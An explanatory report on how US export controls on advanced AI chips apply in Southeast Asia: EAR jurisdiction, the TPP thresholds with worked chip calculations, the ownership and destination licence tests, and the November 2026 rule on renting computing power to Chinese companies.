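# Enforcement of US AI chip export controls across Southeast Asia

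## Which AI chips are controlled, and whose law controls them

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods can go to certain countries, buyers or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, mainly to keep China from using those processors to modernise its armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses.

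Many of these processors are now in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. American and Chinese companies both want computing power there, and each country has its own trade law. BIS tightened the rules for the region with its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ("the November 2026 rule"), in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a US licence to send the chips to those four countries and Brazil, but exempts US-owned buyers. It also requires a licence when a data centre anywhere will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Both requirements depend on the claim that US law still applies to a chip after it has left the United States, and even to a chip that was never there.

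### How US law follows a chip abroad

An H100 chip running in a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, may never have entered the United States. The Californian company Nvidia designed the H100, a widely used AI processor, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricated it, on a process that the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page lists as "TSMC 4N". The chip could have gone from Taiwan to a server factory and then to Johor.

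*Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, sets out several ways BIS can claim jurisdiction over such a chip. All items of US origin are subject to the EAR "wherever located". So are foreign-made goods in which controlled US components exceed a set share of the value, 25 percent for most destinations. The most important route for AI chips is the foreign direct product rule. It covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Chips from a foundry that relies on American chipmaking tools can meet this test. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to items bound for "any location worldwide", so it covers shipments to Thailand as well as to China.

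Whether a chip subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the country, the buyer and the use. BIS warns readers not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence. Because BIS has jurisdiction over these chips, it can impose a licence requirement later, including on chips that companies have already installed.

The duties also continue after the first sale. Under the EAR, sending a chip from the United States to Singapore is an export, and sending it on from Singapore to Johor is a reexport. If one Johor company sells it to another, or the same company puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Each step can need its own licence. Shipping a covered chip from Taiwan to Johor is also a reexport, even if the chip was never in the United States. An export that passes through Singapore on its way to Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia.

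Local law still applies alongside the EAR. A Malaysian reseller has to comply with both Malaysian rules and the EAR, and satisfying one is no defence under the other. US statute authorises the Commerce Department to investigate abroad, demand information, and check buyers before licensing and shipments after delivery. But part 734 of the EAR also commits BIS officials to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. BIS can assert jurisdiction over a server in Bangkok on its own authority, but it will usually need some cooperation from Thailand or the operator to get an inspector into the building.

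### How BIS measures a chip

An advanced AI chip, for present purposes, is one that falls under entry 3A090 of the US control list, or a server under entry 4A090 that contains such a chip. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually matches the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores, and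 a chip that can work at several bit lengths gets its highest score.

For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that saves time by skipping zeros, and NVIDIA's datasheet notes that the speed is half as high without it. BIS counts only the dense figure, without the shortcut:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations a second

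1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit calculation gives the same answer because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. Using the advertised speed by mistake would give 31,664, double the legal value.

The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 also falls under the top tier of control if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a designer could stay under the limit by making smaller chips, and customers could buy more of them. A lower tier covers some less powerful data centre chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside entry 3A090 if they score below 4,800, which exempts most consumer hardware. A server that contains even one top-tier chip is itself controlled under entry 4A090.

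TPP measures a chip's maximum arithmetic speed and ignores memory, which can limit performance just as much in practice. BIS acknowledged this in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales to China that paired a TPP limit of 21,000 with a separate limit on memory bandwidth. TPP is still the common unit. Under the November 2026 rule, whether a data centre needs a licence for the computing power it rents out depends on the total TPP available to Chinese customers.

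### Who holds the chips and who uses them

Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys H100 servers and sells them to a Malaysian investment company. The investment company installs them in a property firm's building in Johor and hires a cloud operator to run them. The operator's largest customer is an AI developer in Shenzhen. The developer has remote access, meaning it sends its data and programs to the servers over a network and receives the results.

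| Party | Role | Holds the hardware? | Uses the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Designs the chip and has a foundry fabricate it | Until sale | No |
| Server maker | Builds chips into complete machines | During assembly | No |
| Reseller | Buys machines and sells them on | Briefly, if at all | No |
| Chip owner | Has legal title to the machines | Owns them, often in someone else's building | Sometimes |
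| Data centre landlord | Supplies the building, power and cooling | On its premises, without owning them | No |
| Cloud operator | Runs the machines and sells access | Controls them day to day | Sometimes |
| Tenant | Rents computing power | No | Yes |

One company often fills several of these roles. A large American cloud company may own the chips and the building and run the service, while a smaller project may split these roles among firms in four countries.

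Export law developed around the people who handle goods. Part 734 lists the usual parties to a transaction as the purchaser, the intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end-user. In the Johor example, the reseller might be the intermediate consignee and the investment company the ultimate consignee. The Shenzhen developer neither buys nor receives the servers, and it may not appear on any shipping document. The January 2026 rule calls such customers "remote end users". A company applying under the rule's relaxed policy to ship chips to China must list certain remote end users, including any with a Chinese parent, and the ultimate consignee must screen for unauthorised ones.

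Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived also needs a licence. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain it. In the example, that could be a company that never dealt with Nvidia.

The controls depend on a company's ownership as well as its location. BIS already required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The same rule covered any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, was headquartered in one of those places. A Singapore-registered subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts as Chinese under this rule, even if all of its staff and servers are in Singapore.

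### Diversion, concealed ownership and legal gaps

Officials and journalists use "circumvention" for several kinds of conduct, and not all of them have been illegal.

Diversion means sending a chip to a user or place other than the one declared or licensed. If the Johor servers go on to Shenzhen without a licence, that is an unlawful reexport. In concealed ownership, the buyer hides a Chinese parent company, perhaps behind a nominee shareholder or a newly formed local company, to avoid the licence that the parent's nationality would trigger. The hardware can stay at its declared location, in which case a customs officer could not detect the scheme by counting the servers.

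The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the treatment of rented computing power to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. On Wiley's reading, US export controls did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries to which it could not have shipped the chips. A Chinese developer that rented H100s in Johor under its own name was using a legal gap, since no rule forbade the rental, whereas undetected smuggling falls into an enforcement gap, where authorities fail to detect or punish the breach of an existing rule.

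Official language tends to blur the difference between breaking the rules and using gaps in them. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI), BIS said the new controls would ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through data centres in third countries. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the closing of "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". "Loophole" is more accurate, since it implies that the rules did not cover the practice.

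There is some dispute about how far renting chips remotely fell outside the EAR. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The 2009 and 2014 opinions are good evidence that renting was lawful in itself. But they concerned a service, and shipping the hardware remained subject to the EAR throughout. The opinions would therefore not have protected a buyer who lied about where the chips were going or who owned them.

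More inspectors can narrow an enforcement gap, but they cannot stop conduct that is legal. Adding smuggled chips to those that Chinese companies rented before 19 November 2026 roughly indicates how much computing power China obtained, but greatly overstates how much law-breaking took place. The November 2026 rule has closed part of the legal gap, although it does not cover rentals too small to count as significant. Where tenants or landlords ignore the rule, an enforcement gap will replace the legal one.

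### How the controls developed

BIS issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it cited China's military-civil fusion strategy, which uses civilian industry and research to strengthen the armed forces, and restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, and items for Chinese supercomputers. In October 2023, BIS replaced the original chip criteria with the simpler TPP and performance density tests and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to more countries. It would presume approval for many of the added destinations, but not for buyers with a Chinese parent company.

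The most ambitious version of the controls was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system, and it introduced Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls on the model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI systems. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, countries and companies that accepted security conditions would get the best chips and models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

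Replacing the rule took eighteen months, and its text remained in the regulations in the meantime. A February correction (Federal Register, 2025) had confirmed a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, and the codified EAR still contained the provision on model weights as late as August 2026. Exporters had to work out which parts of the unenforced rule still mattered, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity about provisions that had codified older guidance.

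During the same period the administration loosened one control on China itself. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to ship chips of up to roughly the power of Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China case by case, rather than presuming denial as before. The H100 is below both of the rule's technical limits. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries, so a Chinese group had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

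The November 2026 rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That provision most clearly brings a Taiwanese-made chip in Johor under American law. The 2023 version of the foreign direct product rule covered fewer destinations.

### Why American and Chinese demand meets in Southeast Asia

Ordinary commercial reasons explain much of Southeast Asia's appeal. In *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, a 2026 news analysis for *The Straits Times*, Philip Wen reports that US and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars in the region in search of land, electricity and a foothold in fast-growing digital markets. Its governments have also presented themselves as neutral and eager to do business with both countries.

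The export rules help to explain why Chinese companies were willing to rent capacity in other companies' data centres. A Chinese developer needed a licence to buy an H100, at home or through a foreign subsidiary, and for most of the period since 2022 BIS presumed that it would refuse one. BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement on Malaysian companies with no Chinese parent, so they could buy the same chip and rent it to the developer. Data centres in Johor could therefore sell Chinese customers access to chips that those customers could not readily buy. American cloud companies faced no such barrier but came to Johor too, so the controls cannot account for the whole building boom.

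## Which Southeast Asian buyers now need a US licence

Until 19 November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could, in practice, buy H100 servers for a data centre in Johor without a US licence. It now needs one, although an American company buying the same servers for a data centre in Johor does not. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore also needs a licence and, according to BIS, has needed one since 2023.

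A seller has to run two tests, because either can trigger a licence requirement on its own. The destination test is based on the country where the chip will be, and the ultimate-parent test is based on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

### The two tests before November 2026

Both tests took roughly their present form in November 2023. BIS extended the destination licence requirement from China and Macau to most members of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, its lists for national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes. Hawkins put the total at 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026). Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar were on the BIS lists, but Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were not.

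BIS added the ultimate-parent test because a company from a listed country could otherwise have easily avoided the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. A parent company can count as Chinese even if it is incorporated elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou, so a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba has a Chinese ultimate parent.

This leaves sellers to research who owns their customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advises exporters to identify a customer's parent companies and where they are headquartered before shipping, because the customer's own address and headquarters are not enough. Minority Chinese stakes are harder to assess. On a plain reading, a 30 percent stake in a Malaysian operator does not change its ultimate parent. It is still a reason to look further, because shareholders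 can control a company through agreements that a share register does not show.

The ultimate-parent test is separate from BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends restrictions on companies named on the Entity List and similar lists to firms those companies own. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, and the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension does not affect the ultimate-parent test, which covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group even if no US list names the group.

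### Did the ultimate-parent test lapse for a year?

From May 2025 to May 2026, companies and even US officials disagreed about whether BIS was still applying the ultimate-parent test to the most powerful chips. The disagreement began with the AI Diffusion Rule's redrafting of the test in January 2025. The 2023 version, in section 744.23 of the EAR, covered both the more powerful chips, listed in paragraph "a" of entries 3A090 and 4A090, and the less powerful ones in paragraph "b". The AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the "a" chips, which include the H100, into section 742.6, where it became part of a new requirement for a licence to ship such chips to any buyer in any country.

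Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. By then, the ultimate-parent test for the most powerful chips appeared only in the provision that BIS had said it would largely ignore. Hawkins reports that most people understood the 45 countries were still subject to the controls, but BIS said nothing about buyers elsewhere.

An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened", argued that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips through subsidiaries in most of the world. BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement ("The answer is yes"). It reasoned that the ultimate-parent test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule's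 new requirements did not cover the test.

A BIS official told Hawkins that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had shipped to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence had broken the law. Other Trump officials and some export control practitioners held that the requirement was not in effect until BIS published its position. The memo also alleged, without evidence, that BIS had confirmed the loophole to one company in a written advisory opinion in spring 2026. The BIS official called the allegation false, but when Hawkins asked about other written communications, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

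BIS has the stronger argument about the text, because section 742.6 required a licence throughout and announcing that a rule will not be enforced does not repeal it. Hawkins reports that some companies kept applying for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. The objection to BIS's position is that exporters lacked clear notice. In late 2025, an exporter would have found a licence requirement in section 742.6 covering every buyer in the world and a public promise not to enforce most of it. BIS had not said that Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia fell outside that promise. Greenberg Traurig agrees with BIS that the 2023 requirement survived, but also writes of "industry-wide confusion" and the possibility of inadvertent violations. This was closer to an enforcement gap than a legal one, though BIS's announcement had made it hard for companies to tell the difference.

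Nvidia could not have used the opening itself. A company official told Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin that the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement directly on Nvidia by letter. AMD, its main American rival, faced a similar control, according to Hawkins. The argument therefore concerned the companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers, which is how customers usually buy them. An Nvidia spokesperson said that its partners had always behaved as though no loophole existed.

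The number of chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries in that year is unknown. One industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that it was in the hundreds of thousands, but a single unnamed source is thin support for a figure that large. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had bought such chips "very likely at scale". Hawkins, writing five days later, said it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2026), cites a surge in purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based. But American and local companies were filling new data centres there too, so the surge does not show who the buyers were.

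BIS guidance allows "bona fide" data centre operators whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR to keep using and servicing their equipment until further notice. It also directs companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig sees as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

The November 2026 rule kept the ultimate-parent test but rewrote the destination test. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed into its worldwide requirement, and then added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS said it added those five countries because of an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there.

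On paper, repealing the worldwide licence requirement mattered as much as adding the five countries. Since May 2025, Philippine companies could buy H100s without a licence because BIS had promised not to enforce a rule that was still in the regulations. The repeal gave those purchases a firmer legal basis, and from the same day Malaysian companies could no longer buy the chips without a licence.

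The licence covers advanced AI chips and, as Morrison Foerster notes, related software and technology. The firm is more exact about the separate control on rented computing power, which it says covers entries 3A090 and 4A090 (except high-bandwidth memory sold on its own) and ".z" items. The ".z" items are products that BIS classifies under another heading, such as encryption equipment, but that contain a chip above the thresholds, so a server maker cannot avoid the control by pointing to the machine's encryption features.

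The five-country licence requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so a Johor operator now needs a licence even to sell spare H100 servers to another Malaysian company. The destination test does not require a licence to keep running servers that arrived lawfully before 19 November, because that is not an export or a transfer. Changing their use could still require one.

Chips going to the five countries need no destination licence if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The exemption depends on reports to BIS, and Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them. A Taiwanese server maker selling to an American cloud company in Johor would therefore have to report the sale.

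A buyer's nationality strongly affects whether it needs a licence. A Japanese company needs no destination licence to buy H100s for Osaka, but it does need one to install them in Singapore, because the exemption does not extend to companies from allied countries. A Singaporean bank also needs a licence to buy them for its own data centre in Singapore.

Whether a project is exempt can also depend on which company owns the hardware. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", meaning the parties that finally receive or use the hardware. An American cloud company that buys servers and puts them in a Malaysian landlord's building should qualify. If the landlord buys the servers and rents their computing power to the American company, the exemption probably doesn't apply, because the American company never receives the machines.

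**Shipments already under way.** BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its savings clause lets qualifying shipments already in transit finish under the old law, so servers that have been ordered but are still in a Taiwanese warehouse do not appear to qualify. Morrison Foerster describes the clause as conditional and limited to 30 days, which would run to 19 December 2026 if counted from the effective date. Within a week, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping to the region.

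A licence requirement can be anything from a formality to a near-ban, depending on the review policy. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises case-by-case review under the control on rented computing power, but does not promise this for the five-country licence. A Malaysian applicant cannot count on the January 2026 policy, which concerns chips going to China and Macau, or on the 2023 presumption of approval, which was for many of the countries BIS added that year. Chinese-owned applicants outside China still face a presumption of denial.

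The Secretary of Commerce can extend the destination licence to any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so Commerce could act without the State Department. BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The consequences it lists include import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. It may also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. This gives a government such as the Philippines' a reason to strictly police chips that arrive without needing a licence.

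A country's inclusion on the list affects its chip designers as well as its buyers. To stop Chinese firms from ordering processors through front companies, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips leaving a foundry are top-tier data centre chips unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A Singapore start-up that designs an advanced processor and has it made in Taiwan may therefore face more obstacles.

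BIS published all this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

### Where the other Southeast Asian countries stand

Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia need a destination licence because BIS named those countries, not because of their country group. Elsewhere in the region, the country group determines whether a licence is needed. The groups below follow the EAR's country table (supplement no. 1 to part 740) as of 2025. BIS amends the table, so a seller has to check the version in force on the day of shipment.

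| Country | US country group | Destination licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A:6 and B | Yes, unless the buyer is US-headquartered |
| Malaysia | B | Yes, unless the buyer is US-headquartered |
| Thailand | B | Yes, unless the buyer is US-headquartered |
| Indonesia | B | Yes, unless the buyer is US-headquartered |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Yes |
| Laos | D:1 | Yes |
| Cambodia | D:1 | Yes |
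| Myanmar | D:1 and D:5 | Yes |
| Philippines | B | No |
| Brunei | B | No |
| Timor-Leste | B | No |

Group B is a broad list of countries that get comparatively easy terms, and Group A:6 gives Singapore some further privileges. BIS named the four countries in the chip rule instead of moving them into Group D, which would have tightened controls on the many other goods that depend on a country's group. It can still lower a country's status, which is among the penalties it threatens for tolerating evasion.

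The exemption for American companies applies only in the five named countries. As the rule is worded, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a destination licence but needs one for a data centre in Hanoi. Vietnam has pressed Washington for years to remove it from D:1. If it succeeds, the destination licence requirement will end unless BIS names Vietnam separately.

Cambodia used to be in both D:1 and D:5, but the State Department's arms embargo list determines membership of D:5, and the department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in November 2025. Chips shipped to Phnom Penh still need a licence because Cambodia remains in D:1. However, a Cambodian company buying chips for a site in Manila should no longer trigger the ultimate-parent test, which covers only D:5 countries and Macau. A company from Myanmar would still trigger it with the same purchase because Myanmar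 is in D:5.

The Philippines, Brunei and Timor-Leste are the only countries in the region where the destination test requires no licence. The ultimate-parent test still applies in all three.

### Five buyers compared

Suppose that each company below wants to buy H100 servers in December 2026, that no shipment was under way when the rule took effect, and that no Chinese company will rent the computing power. Batam is an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore.

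| Buyer and site | Ultimate-parent test | Destination test | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company in Johor | Clear: American parent | Malaysia is listed, but the US exemption applies | No, if the seller meets the reporting conditions |
| Malaysian operator in Johor | Clear: Malaysian parent | Triggered | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Triggered | Triggered | Yes |
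| Indonesian telecoms company in Batam | Clear: Indonesian parent | Triggered | Yes |
| Philippine operator in Manila | Clear: Philippine parent | Clear | No |

The two Johor buyers differ only in where their parent companies are based. If an American group bought the Malaysian operator outright, the operator's later purchases could qualify for the exemption. If the American cloud company sold its Johor business to Malaysian investors, that business would need a licence for its next batch of servers.

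The new destination licence requirement changes little for the Singapore subsidiary, which already needed a US licence under the ultimate-parent test because its parent is Chinese. Moving the project to Manila would remove the destination requirement, but the subsidiary would still need a licence under the ultimate-parent test unless its ownership really changed.

The telecoms company in Batam may well buy through a dealer in Singapore, and the route affects how many licences the deal needs. Servers that only pass through Singapore count as a single shipment to Indonesia. If the dealer imports them into Singapore as stock and finds the Indonesian buyer later, the export to Singapore and the re-export to Indonesia each need their own authorisation.

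The Manila operator can buy without a licence for now, but the chips stay subject to the EAR after they arrive. Sending surplus servers to a Malaysian company in Johor would be a reexport to a listed country and would need a licence. Serving Chinese customers from Manila could also need one, because the control on rented computing power applies to data centres in every country.

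## When renting computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence

If the Philippine operator in the last comparison rents 1,000 of its H100s to a developer in Shenzhen, it will need a US licence, even though the chips stay in Manila. The requirement is in section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added through the November 2026 rule. It also covers American cloud companies. Their exemption in Johor applies only to the destination licence, so an American company with a large Chinese tenant there still needs a licence under section 744.24.

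### Why BIS did not treat renting as an export

The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. When a developer in Shenzhen rents an H100 in Johor, Malaysia, the developer's data goes there and the results come back, but the chip does not move. The 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions placed such rentals outside the EAR.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* connects the two opinions to BIS's general position on remote use. BIS treated shipping software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. Foreigners could use software on a US server over a network without an export taking place, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. By the same reasoning, a customer who rented a chip had received nothing that BIS controlled.

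A Chinese company that rents computing power keeps the model it trains, which is valuable. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of certain advanced models, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the entry for those weights from the control list. BIS now controls the computing power used to train a Chinese company's model more tightly than the finished model.

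### How section 744.24 works around the opinions

The November 2026 rule does not reverse either opinion. According to Wiley, it "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not "entirely upend" it. BIS still does not license the rental contract itself, but it does license the chips that the provider needs to fulfil it.

BIS already claims jurisdiction over an H100 wherever it goes. It can therefore require a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chip based on how it will be used, as it has long done for goods that might help to build nuclear weapons or missiles. Section 744.24 requires a licence if the chip will be used in a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. For chips already in place, BIS relies on the principle that a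 change of use or user within one country is an in-country transfer.

This method probably does not work inside the United States. Chips that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia are never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", but its summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers". Section 744.24 therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia, although it covers the same rental in Johor.

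BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. A Chinese group that wants to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so under the rules as written it has a better chance of renting computing power on a large scale than of owning the chips.

### Knowledge and indirect access

A seller needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will serve Chinese companies on this scale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when someone disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. For example, a Taiwanese server maker would struggle to deny knowledge if it sold 1,000 H100s to a Johor operator whose website named a Chinese AI developer as its main customer. If the operator had no Chinese customers and no visible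 plans to find any, the sale would need only the destination licence.

BIS also tells data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. A seller that asks them no questions therefore takes a legal risk, although a server maker knows far less about a data centre's tenants than the operator that bills them.

The access can be direct or indirect, and the computing power can go "to or for" a Chinese company. This wording matters most when the operator rents through a reseller. Suppose a Johor operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company, which rents all of them to the developer in Shenzhen. The operator's only customer is Singaporean, but the developer has indirect access to all of the chips. An operator that knows this needs a licence. If the reseller concealed its customer, the operator might lack the necessary knowledge, but the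 reseller would still have it. BIS extends the duty to any "other party making the transfer", which is broad enough to include a reseller that redirects the chips to a Chinese user.

The word "for" also seems to cover work done by a contractor. If a Singapore consultancy uses 1,000 H100s to train a model for Alibaba, Alibaba benefits from the computing power without logging in.

It is harder to classify a Singapore company that runs its own model on 2,000 H100s and sells the model's answers to Chinese businesses. Those customers cannot choose what the chips do, and many may share the same machines, so they look more like users of a finished product than renters of computing power. But BIS says it wants to limit the computing power available for running advanced models as well as for training them, so a single Chinese customer that used most of the capacity could plausibly count as having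 indirect access.

### A company that moves from China to Singapore

Section 744.24 uses the same headquarters and ultimate-parent tests as the older control on buying chips. A tenant's nationality therefore depends on its corporate structure, not on where its staff work. A Singapore company with engineers in Beijing does not count as Chinese, even if those engineers log in to the Johor servers from there.

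An AI company founded in Beijing might try to avoid the control by moving to Singapore. If it registers a holding company there but its executives continue to run the business from Beijing, its headquarters are probably still in Beijing, just as Alibaba's registration in the Cayman Islands does not put its headquarters there. If its management does relocate and no Chinese company remains above it in the ownership chain, the company falls outside the control on a plain reading.

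Many cases will be less clear. The chief executive may divide the year between two cities, or the founders may keep a Beijing company that owns the patents and employs the researchers. Chinese venture funds may together hold most of the shares without any one fund being a parent. BIS expects due diligence to cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, which is broader than the test for needing a licence. An operator therefore has to investigate Chinese investors whose stakes may turn out not to affect whether a licence is needed.

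### What 12,000,000 TPP means in hardware

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 scores 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A tenant can therefore rent up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so the threshold allows for at most 94 full servers.

The GB200 belongs to Nvidia's next generation, and Nvidia sells it in racks of 72 processors. Its data sheet for the rack gives 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, which BIS does not count. Halving that figure and dividing by 72 gives the dense speed of one processor:

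720,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 72 = 5,000 trillion operations a second

5,000 × 8 bits = 40,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 processors

Four full racks hold 288 processors, which is under the limit of 300, and a fifth rack raises the total to 360. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module that joins two of these processors to a conventional one, so 300 processors make up 150 modules.

The newer GB300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, at about 15,000 trillion dense operations a second. This raises its score to 60,000 TPP, so a tenant reaches the limit with 200 of them. But the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits, so those 200 processors have only two-thirds of the 8-bit speed of 300 GB200s. A developer that trains at 8 bits or more therefore gets less useful computing power for the same TPP if it rents GB300s.

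A Chinese company renting 757 H100s, just under the limit, still has substantial computing power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its 2024 technical report on the V3 model that training took about 2.79 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak 8-bit speed but slower connections between chips. A tenant running 757 H100s around the clock would reach that total in about five months. V3 is now two years old, and leading developers use far larger clusters. The limit therefore slows a tenant that wants to train a model near the frontier, but leaves it plenty of capacity for smaller models and for serving customers.

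TPP also measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for one week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 for a year does not, although it gets almost 20 times as many chip-hours. Operators that sell capacity for short periods could therefore need licences for customers whose total use is modest.

### Several tenants and several buildings

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre. Each is far below the limit, but together they have 900 chips and about 14.2 million TPP. Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate threshold for computing power supplied to "companies" with Chinese headquarters, which suggests adding the three together, but BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. A cautious operator will add them up, so a small new tenant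 can push a data centre over the limit and create a licence requirement affecting all three.

The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, not to the total a company rents. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of ten separate sites run by ten different operators, it has 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold, yet none of the operators appears to need a licence.

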